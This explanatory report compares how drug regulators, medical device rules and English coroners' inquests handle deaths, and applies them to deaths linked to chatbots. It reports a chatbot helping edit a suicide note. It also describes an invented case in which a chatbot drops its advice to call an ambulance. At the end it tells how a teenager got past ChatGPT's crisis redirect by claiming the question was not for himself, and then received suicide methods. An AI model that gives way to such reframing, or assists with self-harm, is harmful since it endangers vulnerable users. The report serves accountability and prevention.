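Regulators learn more by pooling reports. A signal is a pattern across case reports that suggests a possible causal link worth testing. A common way to find one is to compare the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular event with the same share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 2,000 reports on one drug, 40 of them about suicide, and 1,000,000 reports on all other drugs, 5,000 of them about suicide. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the share for that drug is four times as high.

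- Share for this drug: 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%
- Share for all other drugs: 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5%
- Ratio: 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

A proportional reporting ratio of 4 for suicide means that suicide makes up four times as large a share of a drug's side-effect reports as of the reports for other drugs. It doesn't mean that people who take the drug are four times as likely to die by suicide, because the calculation doesn't include how many people take it. The FDA warns users of its public database that the reports can't show how often an event occurs.

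The ratio is also easy to distort. The guideline calls the rise in reports that follows a lawsuit or press coverage "stimulated reporting". If a newspaper story brings in 40 more suicide reports on this drug, the share becomes 80 out of 2,040, or 3.9%, and the ratio nearly doubles to 7.8 although the drug hasn't changed. Unrelated complaints have the opposite effect. If 6,000 reports of rashes are added instead, the original 40 suicide reports fall to 0.5% of the total, and the ratio drops to 1. Duplicates can also distort the ratio, since a sister, a doctor and a lawyer may all report the same death.

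Some drugs would have a high ratio no matter how safe they were. People who take antidepressants are usually depressed, so suicide will always make up a large share of the reports. The FDA treats a signal as a reason to investigate. It posts a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and updates each entry until it either acts or decides that no action is necessary.

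### What it took to settle the antidepressant question

By the early 2000s, doctors and families were worried that antidepressants made some young people suicidal. A case report could describe a depressed 15-year-old who began taking an antidepressant and three weeks later talked of killing herself. But depression alone can make people suicidal, so even the most detailed report could not show whether she would have become suicidal without the drug.

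Randomised trials could show whether antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in groups of patients, because chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, so both groups start out equally ill. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 existing trials in children and teenagers, all but one from the manufacturers' own drug programmes. The trials covered nine drugs and 4,582 patients, according to HealthDay's *Antidepressants May Be Tied to Modest Suicide Risk in Children*. The reviewers found 209 suicide-related events. They classed 89 as definite suicidal thoughts or behaviour, their main measure, and 120 as possible, according to FDAnews' *Antidepressants May Increase Suicide Risk in Children, Says Article*.

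Young patients on the drugs had 1.95 times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), or one to three extra cases for every 100 treated. Only one of the trials had shown a statistically significant difference by itself, so even a placebo-controlled trial was usually too small to answer the question alone.

Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but only about 0.1 suicides would be expected in a group of that size in the general population over two months. The trials could detect a change in suicidal thinking but were far too small to detect a change in deaths. Psychiatric Times notes that they didn't document past suicide attempts and generally left out patients who were already suicidal. It also raises the possibility that patients on the drugs reported more of their thoughts because they had become more communicative. That might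 explain some of the extra suicidal thoughts, but it's a less convincing explanation for the extra attempts.

The FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, but it did not tell doctors to stop prescribing antidepressants to young people. Its reviewers stressed in MDedge that prescribers should balance the risk against clinical need. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* reports on a later analysis of 27 trials, in which 61% of young people with depression responded to the drugs and 50% to placebo. The gap was much wider for anxiety disorders.

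The agency later extended the warning to everyone under 25, and by then some researchers thought it was doing harm. Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) appeared alongside news of a study led by Robert Gibbons of the University of Illinois at Chicago. The study linked rising youth suicide in the United States and the Netherlands to a fall in prescriptions after the warnings. This correlation is much weaker evidence than 24 randomised trials. Still, if the warnings frightened families away from a treatment that worked, they left some children worse off.

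Chatbots raise the same difficulty, since people may seek them out because they are already lonely or depressed. To find out whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk across all its users, somebody has to compare similar people who got different versions of it.

### The base-rate objection

In the United States, about 14 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million users and they die by suicide at that rate, about 14,000 of them will die this way each year, or about 38 a day, whatever the product does.

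The number of known deaths can't show whether a chatbot is dangerous or safe. If the product raised or lowered its users' risk by 5%, there would be 700 more or 700 fewer deaths a year. To notice that change, a researcher would have to know how many deaths to expect among these users to within a few per cent, and they differ from the general population in age, country and state of mind. It is therefore a mistake for a critic to infer danger from the number of lawsuits, or for a developer to infer safety because the known cases are a tiny fraction of its users.

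The objection is a good answer to arguments based on the number of deaths, but a much weaker answer to evidence from chat logs. Given the base rate of suicide, we can expect some of ChatGPT's users to die that way, but this doesn't explain why ChatGPT would help one of them edit a suicide note, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother found it had done. Helping with the note was a failure whether or not it changed the outcome, and other developers can test for the same failure without knowing how many people died.

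### The reports that never arrive

Doctors and patients don't report most side effects of medicines. The usual figure comes from a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, which found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The rate varied widely between studies and was somewhat lower for serious reactions than for mild ones.

Legal duties to report side effects are not always met. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, complains of "widespread illegal delays" by drug manufacturers, citing a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report, and the newsletter wants it to start using that power. The newsletter reads the evidence as an advocate, but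 the study it relies on dealt with serious and unexpected events, which manufacturers must report within 15 days.

Deaths involving chatbots are probably reported less completely than side effects of medicines. A doctor who sees a strange reaction knows which drugs the patient takes and has a form to fill in, whereas a chatbot's role in a death usually becomes known only if relatives find the chat log. The known cases will also be skewed towards the kinds recently in the news, because families who have read about a similar lawsuit are more likely to look.

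Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report harms and allowing users to do so. They also recommend that a new system start with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find. Death is a good place to start, since people rarely dispute whether it has happened. Deciding which deaths count as linked to a chatbot is harder. The four-fact test offers a workable standard, under which a death counts if a real person with first-hand knowledge suspects a connection.

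### A case report for a chatbot death

The table adapts the American fields to an invented case. A man asks a chatbot about chest pain and dies of a heart attack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Code 0417; male, 52 |
| Reporter | His sister, who found the conversation on his tablet; not a health professional |
| Received by the company | June 9; first report due June 24 |
| Event and outcome | Heart attack on June 2; fatal |
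| Suspect product | General-purpose chatbot; exact model version and hidden instructions in use that evening |
| Reason for use | Advice about chest pain |
| Amount of use | 46 messages in under five hours; an occasional user for 14 months |
| Tests | Autopsy found a blocked coronary artery |
| History and other products | High blood pressure; smoker; also searched the web that evening |
| Narrative | At 7:10 pm he described pressure in his chest and an aching arm, and the chatbot told him to call an ambulance. At 7:40 he mentioned a heavy meal. The chatbot suggested indigestion and did not bring up the ambulance again. The classifier flagged nothing. His last message was at 11:50 pm. |
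| Eased on stopping? Returned on restarting? | Not applicable |
| Company's evaluation | The later replies may have delayed a call for help. Whether he would have called, or survived, is unknown. |
| Status | First report; the company is still checking why the classifier missed the conversation |

The table doesn't name or quote the man, but another developer could still use it to build a test. The developer could describe a heart attack to its own chatbot, mention a big dinner half an hour later and see whether the advice changes. The company also concedes little in the report. It says that its product gave bad advice, which the sister could already prove, and leaves the cause of death open.

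Some of the fields don't suit AI conversations well. The amount of use stands in for a dose, but it is a less consistent measure than 400 milligrams of lamotrigine, because 46 messages might contain one dangerous reply or none. Wan's log had more than 270,000 messages, and the ones about her taper mattered far more than the total. The model version replaces the lot number on a box of pills, but the match is looser because the same version can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A developer can run the conversation again to see how often the bad reply recurs. This is a little like restarting a drug, but it doesn't involve the patient, and it is closer to the technical examination that device makers carry out on a failed product.

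Chatbots have no equivalent of a drug label, an official list of known harms, so there is no standard for deciding which harms are "unexpected". A developer could write such a list, starting with OpenAI's admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations. The developer could then include deaths that fit a listed failure in a periodic report, and report new kinds of failure within 15 days. A developer might list failures just to delay reporting deaths. The drug guideline guards against this by counting a listed reaction as unexpected when it kills someone, unless the label says it can be fatal.

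Drug companies also describe events using a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, and send reports in a common electronic format, according to FDA. The closest equivalent for chatbots is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which defines 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The researchers had a language model apply these definitions to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model agreed with the researchers at 0.57, and the researchers agreed with each other at 0.61. That's good enough for counting patterns across a long log, but unreliable for classifying a single message that might decide a case.

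The biggest gap is the lack of a shared database. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, but Bommasani and colleagues note that it relies mostly on the press, so it would miss deaths that go unreported there. A developer that filled in every line of the table above would still have only its own cases. Calculating even the crude ratio for one chatbot against the rest would require reports from several developers, in the same format, covering harms that nobody sued over as well as those that made the news.

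## How makers of medical devices report deaths

In the United States, a device maker that learns of a death possibly linked to its product has to report it to the FDA, as a drug company does, and also has to investigate the event and evaluate the cause. The rules take advantage of the fact that a maker can often get a device such as an insulin pump back and test it, whereas a drug company can't examine a pill that the patient has swallowed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) contains the full set of duties.

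### Who has to report, and when

A hospital or nursing home has ten work days to tell both the FDA and the maker about a patient's death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The maker has 30 calendar days to report the death after any of its employees learns of it from any source, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The maker has five work days if it finds that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A trend in the maker's own data can start that shorter deadline.

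The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sets a shorter deadline for deaths. The maker must report a death as soon as it suspects a link with its device, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. The first report can be incomplete.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or nursing home (US) | A patient's death | 10 work days |
| Maker (US) | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days |
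| Maker (US) | An event that calls for urgent action to protect the public | 5 work days |
| Maker (US) | New information about an earlier report | 30 calendar days |
| Maker (EU) | A death | 10 days |
| Maker (EU) | A serious threat to public health | 2 days |

If ChatGPT were a medical device, the Raines' complaint would have required OpenAI to report the death by September 25, 2025, or by September 5 if it had happened in the EU. Hospitals must also report deaths linked to medical devices, but nobody outside the developer has a duty to report a death linked to a chatbot.

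American makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A malfunction here means any failure to perform as intended. OpenAI has admitted that its classifier underrated dangerous content, which is a failure of this kind. Under device rules, the company would have had to consider reporting such failures before anyone died. A chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to file an enormous number of these reports, so it would need a way to group them.

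The device rules are weaker than the drug rules in one respect. A maker does not have to report a death if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. That person can be the company's own risk manager. The company has to keep the reasoning on file, where FDA staff can inspect it, but the public does not learn about the death.

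OpenAI's court answer in the Raine case would not have been enough to qualify for this exception. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but the device rule covers any product that "was or may have been a factor". The definition expressly includes deaths that result from poor design or user error. OpenAI could therefore have argued in a report that Adam misused ChatGPT, but it would still have had to file one. As with medicines, filing would not have been an admission of fault.

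### Examining the product that failed

A maker must include everything "reasonably known" to it. Under the regulation, this covers information the company already has, could get by contacting whoever reported the death, or could find out by testing the device. If something is missing, the maker has to explain why and describe how it tried to get it.

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the required contents. For an insulin pump, the maker gives the model, serial and lot numbers, the date of manufacture, who was operating the pump, and what other medical products the patient was using. It states whether the pump was returned and when. It summarises the findings of its evaluation or explains why it didn't evaluate the pump. It also enters standard codes for the evaluation's method, result and conclusion, and reports what type of remedial action it took, if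 any.

When the maker learns more, it files a supplement containing only the new, changed or corrected information, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in what circumstances must I submit*. The first version stays on the record, so a reader can see, for example, that a company blamed the user in March and found a cracked seal in May. A company can revise a blog post without leaving a record of what it first said.

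European makers must also inform the authorities before they alter a device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, a rule that would suit chatbots well. Replacing a faulty part in a pump, for example, might fix the problem but destroy the evidence.

A chatbot developer has the log, the classifier's scores and the reviewers' queue on its own servers, so it doesn't need the family to return anything, and nearly all of this information would count as reasonably known under the American definition. But while a pump stays as it was on the day of the death, the developer may rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions, adjust the classifier or retire the model the following week. To keep the equivalent of the returned pump, it would have to save a copy of the model version, the instructions and the classifier settings before fixing anything. Its staff could then run replay tests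 on that copy.

Device makers often don't examine the device after a report. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, an analysis of FDA databases, counted 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that the maker had evaluated the device in 37% of them. It gives a figure of 55% for stand-alone medical software, but that is 21 out of 38, and 38 is the number of manufacturers in the sample, not the number of reports, which was 215. The 55% figure is therefore too unreliable to show that makers examine software more often. The 37% figure is much more reliable, but most device reports concern malfunctions, and makers may be more thorough after a death.

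### What a stranger sees in MAUDE

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Unlike the public data on medicines, it includes narratives. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, these include a description of the event and often a second text in which the maker adds its evaluation or clarifies earlier statements. Text from follow-up reports appears after the original.

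FDA staff remove some information first. The table shows how a report on a death changes between the maker's filing and the public entry.

| In the maker's report | In the public entry |
|---|---|
| Patient's name or code | Removed |
| Type of event and its date | Shown |
| Brand and model | Shown |
| Serial number | Removed for implants if it would invade the patient's privacy |
| Description of the event | Shown, minus private details |
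| Maker's evaluation | Shown, minus private details and trade secrets |
| Hospital that reported the death | Removed |
| Name of a member of the public who reported it | Removed |

When staff cut a name or a date from a narrative, they often replace it with the code "(b)(6)", which refers to the privacy exemption in American freedom-of-information law. The code "(b)(4)" marks a trade secret. Chatbot developers could label their own redactions this way, so that readers can at least see that something is missing and why.

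A well-completed entry on an insulin pump death shows the public which model the person used, what the family or hospital said had happened, whether the maker got the pump back and what the maker's tests found. If the pump never came back, the entry should at least record that. But readers cannot check the maker's tests, and even a thorough narrative may not establish the cause. openFDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* includes the FDA's warning that cause and effect are especially hard to establish when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

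A patient who asks for a report on their own case gets all the information in it about them. The disclosure rule doesn't guarantee the same access to the relatives of a patient who has died, so device law doesn't settle the question of consent that Sam Altman and Laura Reiley argued over.

MAUDE held 23.6 million master records through 2025, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, but one death can appear several times because each source that reports an event gets its own record.

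### Telling users about a fault

The maker sends a death report to the regulator. People still using the device also need to know about the danger, and in Europe the maker tells them through a field safety notice. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* explains that these notices describe the risks and recommend ways to reduce them.

Under the EU regulation, the notice must let users identify the exact devices affected. It must explain the malfunction and the risk clearly, "without understating the level of risk", and tell users what to do. Except in urgent cases, the maker shows a draft to the regulator first. The regulation also provides for a public database of the notices, and national authorities such as Germany's BfArM post them on their own websites. The maker can send a notice while still investigating a death, and doesn't need to mention the person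 who died.

American recall records serve a similar purpose. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns a software fault in a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care. Class 1 is the most serious category, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The record gives the date Tandem began the recall, February 27, 2025, and the affected software version, 7.9, which users can compare with the version shown on their pump's screen. OpenAI did not give a version number for the software involved after Sam Nelson's overdose.

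The FDA posted the Tandem record on April 11, six weeks after the recall began. An insulin pump user could be seriously harmed in that time, so a public record can't replace a direct message from the company. Chatbot developers can send one more easily than most device makers, since they can show every user a notice the next time the app opens.

### Late, thin and hidden reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked whether makers met the 30-day limit. They examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, including 13,587 about deaths. Makers filed 13.6% of the reports late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, and many others had missing or invalid dates, so only about two-thirds could be shown to be on time. Most of the late reports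 arrived after more than 180 days. These made up 9.1% of all reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), which adds that a small number of companies filed most of the late reports.

Deaths made up only about 0.3% of the reports, so these percentages mainly describe malfunctions and injuries. Makers may well report faster when someone has died. Still, some companies reported late despite a legal deadline, and more would probably do so if the deadline were voluntary.

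Some deaths are hard to find even after the maker has reported them. PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse* summarises a study that used software to search the narratives for patients who had died. In about 17% of the events that ended in death, the person filing the report had chosen another category, such as injury or malfunction, so a search of MAUDE for deaths alone would miss them. The researchers could find these deaths because the narratives were public, which is a good argument for publishing them.

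Many narratives contain little detail. The FDA received 16,849 reports about insulin pumps from 2006 to 2009, including 310 deaths, according to MDedge's *News From the FDA*. Most did not describe what was wrong with the pump, and the agency found that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the cause of death. The most common entry for the device problem was "unknown", at 20%, followed by "replace", which describes what somebody did with the pump, not the fault.

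Nearly a decade later, Associated Press reporters found much the same. In the version of their investigation published by Medical Xpress (2018), many reports lacked critical information, which the FDA acknowledges is a problem for devices in general. Medtronic, a large maker of insulin pumps, had answered "no conclusion can be drawn" more than 80% of the time. Sometimes that answer is honest, particularly if the pump is missing, but a company can also give it every time and still have completed the required field. A chatbot developer that holds the whole log would have less excuse for giving it, and should have to list what it checked first.

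Reports with little detail can still be useful in large numbers. The FDA examined reports and recalls of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body, and found problems across manufacturers and places of use. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pumps*, some of the events may have been user error, but many came from flawed design and engineering, including software defects and confusing controls. Poor design could itself lead users to make mistakes. For insulin pumps, though, an FDA advisory panel judged that problems with users outweighed those with the technology, so pooling reports doesn't always shift blame from the user to the maker.

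The FDA itself was responsible for the worst failure of openness. *Summary Reporting Approval For Adverse Events* (1997) allowed makers of certain devices to replace individual reports of some events with a quarterly table. The agency wanted to save itself and the industry the work of handling each report separately. This was sensible for well-understood faults, since further reports of the same fault add little. But the tables did not go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. An archived copy of the database's introduction, NBER's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database*, warns that it may not include reports made under such arrangements, but few patients would have understood this caveat.

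In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that makers of surgical staplers had publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while hidden files for that year held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA closed the hidden reporting programme and that June released records of 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. Makers were still supposed to report deaths individually while the programme ran, so the secrecy mostly concealed malfunctions and injuries that might have warned surgeons before a patient died. A chatbot developer with thousands of similar failures would also have good reason to summarise them in a table, and this history is a reason to make that table public.

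### Whether a chatbot is a medical device

None of these duties currently applies to ChatGPT. In both the United States and the EU, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device when its maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue. The paper places general-purpose chatbots outside the European device rules because their makers do not intend them for a medical purpose.

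Small design choices can determine whether the device rules cover a chatbot. They probably don't cover one that gives general information about strokes, but they may cover one that tells a particular patient how to treat theirs. Bowen Wan's schedule for stopping lamotrigine looks much more like advice to a particular patient. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, and when it launched a health feature in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such disclaimers help keep a product outside the device rules even if millions of people use it for medical advice.

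Chatbots that present themselves as medical have often escaped regulation in practice. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, 59% of which posed as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". As of September 2024, none had approval from regulators in the EU, the United States or Australia.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any such device. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot therapist for adults with depression, including what evidence the maker should provide and how to monitor the product once people were using it. The committee only advises the FDA, and the meeting covered products with a declared medical purpose. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software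 that helps doctors make decisions. It did not bring general chatbots under the device rules.

Classifying ChatGPT as a medical device would require its maker to report deaths, but it would also impose much heavier requirements. Under the EU's scheme, software that informs medical decisions goes into the highest risk class if a mistake could cause death, and its maker needs clinical evidence and full outside audits. That is reasonable for a program that chooses treatment for stroke patients, but hard to apply to one that also writes cover letters and changes every few weeks. A developer could commit to investigating deaths and reporting the findings without adopting the rest of the scheme or waiting for a regulator to decide whether its chatbot is a medical device.

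## What a coroner's inquest makes public

A coroner is an official who investigates violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. In England and Wales the investigation can lead to an inquest, a public hearing held whether or not anyone has sued. At an inquest the coroner chooses the witnesses and the family can question them, whereas makers of medicines and devices write their own reports on a death. American coroners and medical examiners rarely hold such hearings, which is one reason most of the public facts about deaths linked to chatbots in the United States come from lawsuits.

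### The four questions and the duty to warn

An inquest has to establish who the person was and how, when and where they died (Carter, *What can be learnt from coroners' inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'*, 2026). How they died is usually the hard question. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that, after a suicide, the coroner may look at what made the person's mental health worse and then decide whether it helped to cause the death (Doughty Street Chambers, *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law*, 2026). A long conversation with a chatbot can therefore be evidence.

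The coroner can order people and organisations to hand over documents or give evidence. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is £1,000, a trivial sum for a technology company. Close relatives count as "interested persons", and a company can too. Interested persons can question witnesses, in person or through a lawyer, as long as the questions are relevant. Anyone may attend the inquest, including reporters.

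The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 forbids a conclusion that appears to decide whether a named person committed a crime or whether anyone owes damages. *After a patient dies by suicide*, a guide for trainee psychiatrists, says the coroner's job is not to apportion blame. The coroner may still find that something contributed to the death, and a family may sue afterwards.

If the investigation reveals a continuing danger, the coroner may also have to write a prevention of future deaths report, a letter to somebody with the power to reduce the risk. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, the official guidance to coroners, gives two conditions. The investigation must raise a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths will occur or continue, and the coroner must think that somebody should act. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, but the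 second is a matter of judgement, and two coroners can lawfully reach opposite conclusions on the same facts.

The danger doesn't have to have contributed to the death. Chatbot developers would do well to copy this rule. A company that reads a dead user's log and finds that its classifier missed ten alarming messages could disclose the fault and fix it without first settling whether the fault caused the death.

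A prevention report should be short, with a paragraph or two on the death followed by the specific concerns. The coroner may not prescribe the remedy. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains that juries and coroners could once attach comments on prevention to their verdicts, that a coroner's power to write a report replaced these comments in 1980, and that the power became a duty in 2013.

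The recipient has 56 days to reply. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The Chief Coroner, who leads the coroners of England and Wales, normally publishes the coroner's report and the reply online. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* says that recipients who miss the deadline may be named on a public list. Their names are removed once they reply, so the list would not show that a company had answered a year late.

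The Chief Coroner's staff remove different details than regulators of medicines and devices do. FDA staff delete the patient's name and leave the brand and model. Prevention reports usually name the person who died, but staff delete the names of other individuals and anything that could help a reader die the same way, such as a website used for planning or the amount of a substance. For a chatbot developer, these deletions are a more useful model than the naming of the person who died, because they let a reader learn that a safeguard failed without learning what the chatbot told the user.

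### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. Her family wanted to know what she had been looking at on Meta's Instagram and the image-sharing site Pinterest. At an early hearing the coroner, Andrew Walker, said he would demand her account data from Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat. Adams's *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data* describes these demands as probably the first of their kind in a British inquest.

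The final hearing took place nearly five years after Molly Russell died. The *Duty of Candour letter* (2025) from the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, says that Meta disclosed more than 1,000 of the posts she had engaged with, along with information about accounts Instagram had suggested to her, only in the month before that hearing.

The inquest in September 2022 revealed that in her last six months Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them, roughly one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, an average of more than eleven a day. The count excludes posts she only viewed.

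Executives from both companies gave evidence in person. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing policy, defended many of the posts as safe for teenagers to see and said people should be able to express their feelings. She accepted that some had broken Instagram's rules and apologised. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Both answered questions about particular posts before the court. No chatbot company has yet had to answer such specific questions in public after a user's death.

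The coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", and did not record a suicide. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He did not claim that she would have lived without Instagram, or excuse Instagram because she was already depressed. Companies and families have made these kinds of claims about chatbots. A developer could discuss contribution in the same terms in its public account, although readers would trust its answer less because it came from the company.

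Walker then sent a prevention report to the government and to companies including Meta and Pinterest. He asked the government to consider, among other things, separate platforms for children and adults, which comes close to prescribing a remedy.

### Leo Barber and the limits of British law

Leo Barber was 16 when he died by suicide on November 28, 2023, while under the care of crisis mental health services. Three months earlier, he had used his Gmail address to open an account on a forum where people discuss methods of suicide. The coroner, Edmund Gritt, published his findings in a prevention report to Google on October 9, 2025 (Gritt, 2025, *Leo Barber*). He saw no post that expressly urged Leo to end his life, and thought Leo had probably gone to the site because he was already suicidal. But he found that replies to one of Leo's posts discouraged the method but not the decision to end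 his life. He concluded that the forum had probably reinforced that decision and so contributed to Leo's death.

He also found that clinicians had not carried out a structured risk assessment after an earlier incident, and that Leo would probably not have died when he did if they had, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity*. An inquest can name an online service as one contributor among several, whereas each side in a lawsuit has a reason to blame the death entirely on the other.

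Gritt could make the finding about the forum only because Leo's parents knew, or could guess, his usernames and passwords and gave them to the police. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the British communications regulator, require online services to supply information for a coroner's investigation into a child's death. The coroner sends a notice to Ofcom, Ofcom asks the company, and the company's answer goes back to the coroner. Gritt had also used this process to request Leo's online activity from Google, but he received no information.

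His report therefore raised concerns that vulnerable people, including children, could still reach such material, and that British coroners might be unable to get evidence from a provider outside England and Wales. He argued that blocking investigations creates a risk to life because, taken together, they reduce the risk of future deaths. He took no view on whether Google was right about the law.

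Google replied on December 3, a day before the deadline. Google's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025) says that the American company Google LLC controls British users' data, and that the US Stored Communications Act bars it from handing over stored content except in limited cases. Google had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued". That wording suggests that Ofcom never issued one, which would mean that nobody has tested Google's legal argument.

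The letter lists other ways to get the data. Users can name someone in advance to receive parts of their account after they die. Police in criminal cases can use agreements between the two governments. Relatives can apply to an American court for an order, and Google offers them a template. Few of these routes help a coroner looking into a teenager's suicide. Very few 16-year-olds will have named a recipient, and there may be no crime to investigate, which leaves a bereaved British family to apply to an American court.

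About half of the letter describes how Google Search handles suicide, although Google points out that the coroner had not suggested that Leo found the forum through a search. One sentence, about the practitioners Google consults, also appears word for word in Google (2023), a reply to an earlier prevention report about suicide forums. Google answered within the time limit and gave a reason for not supplying the data, so the letter probably satisfies the regulations. The only new information in it for other families was that Google was discussing access to data with Ofcom and the government.

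Chatbot companies based in the United States could make the same objection, which would be strongest for the text of a user's messages. A law protecting users' stored content gives a company much less reason to withhold information about its own product, such as the name of the model version or the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message.

Section 101 also might not cover the chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) says that the Online Safety Act covers AI services that search the live web or let users share content with one another. ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act probably covers it at least in part. It might not cover a companion app that only generates text. In February 2026 the government announced a plan to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to the University of Technology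 Sydney (UTS, 2026).

### Saving the data before it disappears

A power to demand data is no use if the company has already deleted it. Julian "Jools" Sweeney, a 14-year-old, died in April 2022 from a self-inflicted injury that his mother, Ellen Roome, thinks may have been an online challenge that went wrong. His inquest lasted less than half an hour. The police officer in charge had looked through his devices by hand, without forensic training, and hadn't fully used the download of their contents the police already had. When the officer asked TikTok for data, it refused to provide any without a court order. Doughty Street Chambers explains that she couldn't get one because she wasn't investigating a serious enough crime.

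Roome investigated by herself for years. In July 2026 the High Court quashed the first inquest and ordered a new one. According to UK Inquest Law Blog's *The modern Inquest* (2026), TikTok had deleted some records of the boy's behaviour on the app under its ordinary retention policies before anyone told it that he was dead, though other records survived. Nobody opposed Roome's application, and some of the court's reasons had nothing to do with social media, so the ruling doesn't oblige every coroner to search a dead teenager's accounts. But an inquest that doesn't search them will be harder to defend.

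Roome's campaign also led to "Jools' Law", section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Under it, a senior coroner must tell Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is irrelevant to it. Ofcom must then order online services to keep the child's data for six months, and the coroner can ask for longer. The law was not yet in force when Doughty Street Chambers wrote about it in July 2026.

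The duty begins automatically at the death, so a family wouldn't have to suspect an app before anyone saved the evidence. Molly Rose Foundation's *New Data Bill Changes Mean Families Can Get More Answers* describes an earlier version of a government bill that would have limited the power over data to cases where the coroner suspected suicide. That would have excluded cases where a child was murdered, but ministers widened the power again.

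The law has two obvious gaps for chatbots. It doesn't cover anyone over 17, and Bowen Wan, Sam Nelson and Sophie Rottenberg were all adults. It also requires companies to keep data but doesn't remove the American legal obstacle to handing it over, so a coroner might know that a conversation was preserved on a server in California and still be unable to read it. A developer could close most of the first gap by preserving the log, flags and model version whenever it learns that a user of any age has died.

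### Luca Cella Walker and ChatGPT

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Yateley in Hampshire, died by suicide on May 4, 2025, about three weeks after Adam Raine. His parents had not known he was in distress. At the inquest in Winchester on March 31, 2026, the court heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had helped shape his difficulties, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026).

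Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the court that, hours before he died, Luca had asked ChatGPT about the most successful ways to kill himself. ChatGPT suggested contacting organisations such as Samaritans, a British helpline. Luca got round this by saying he was not asking for himself, and ChatGPT then gave him the information.

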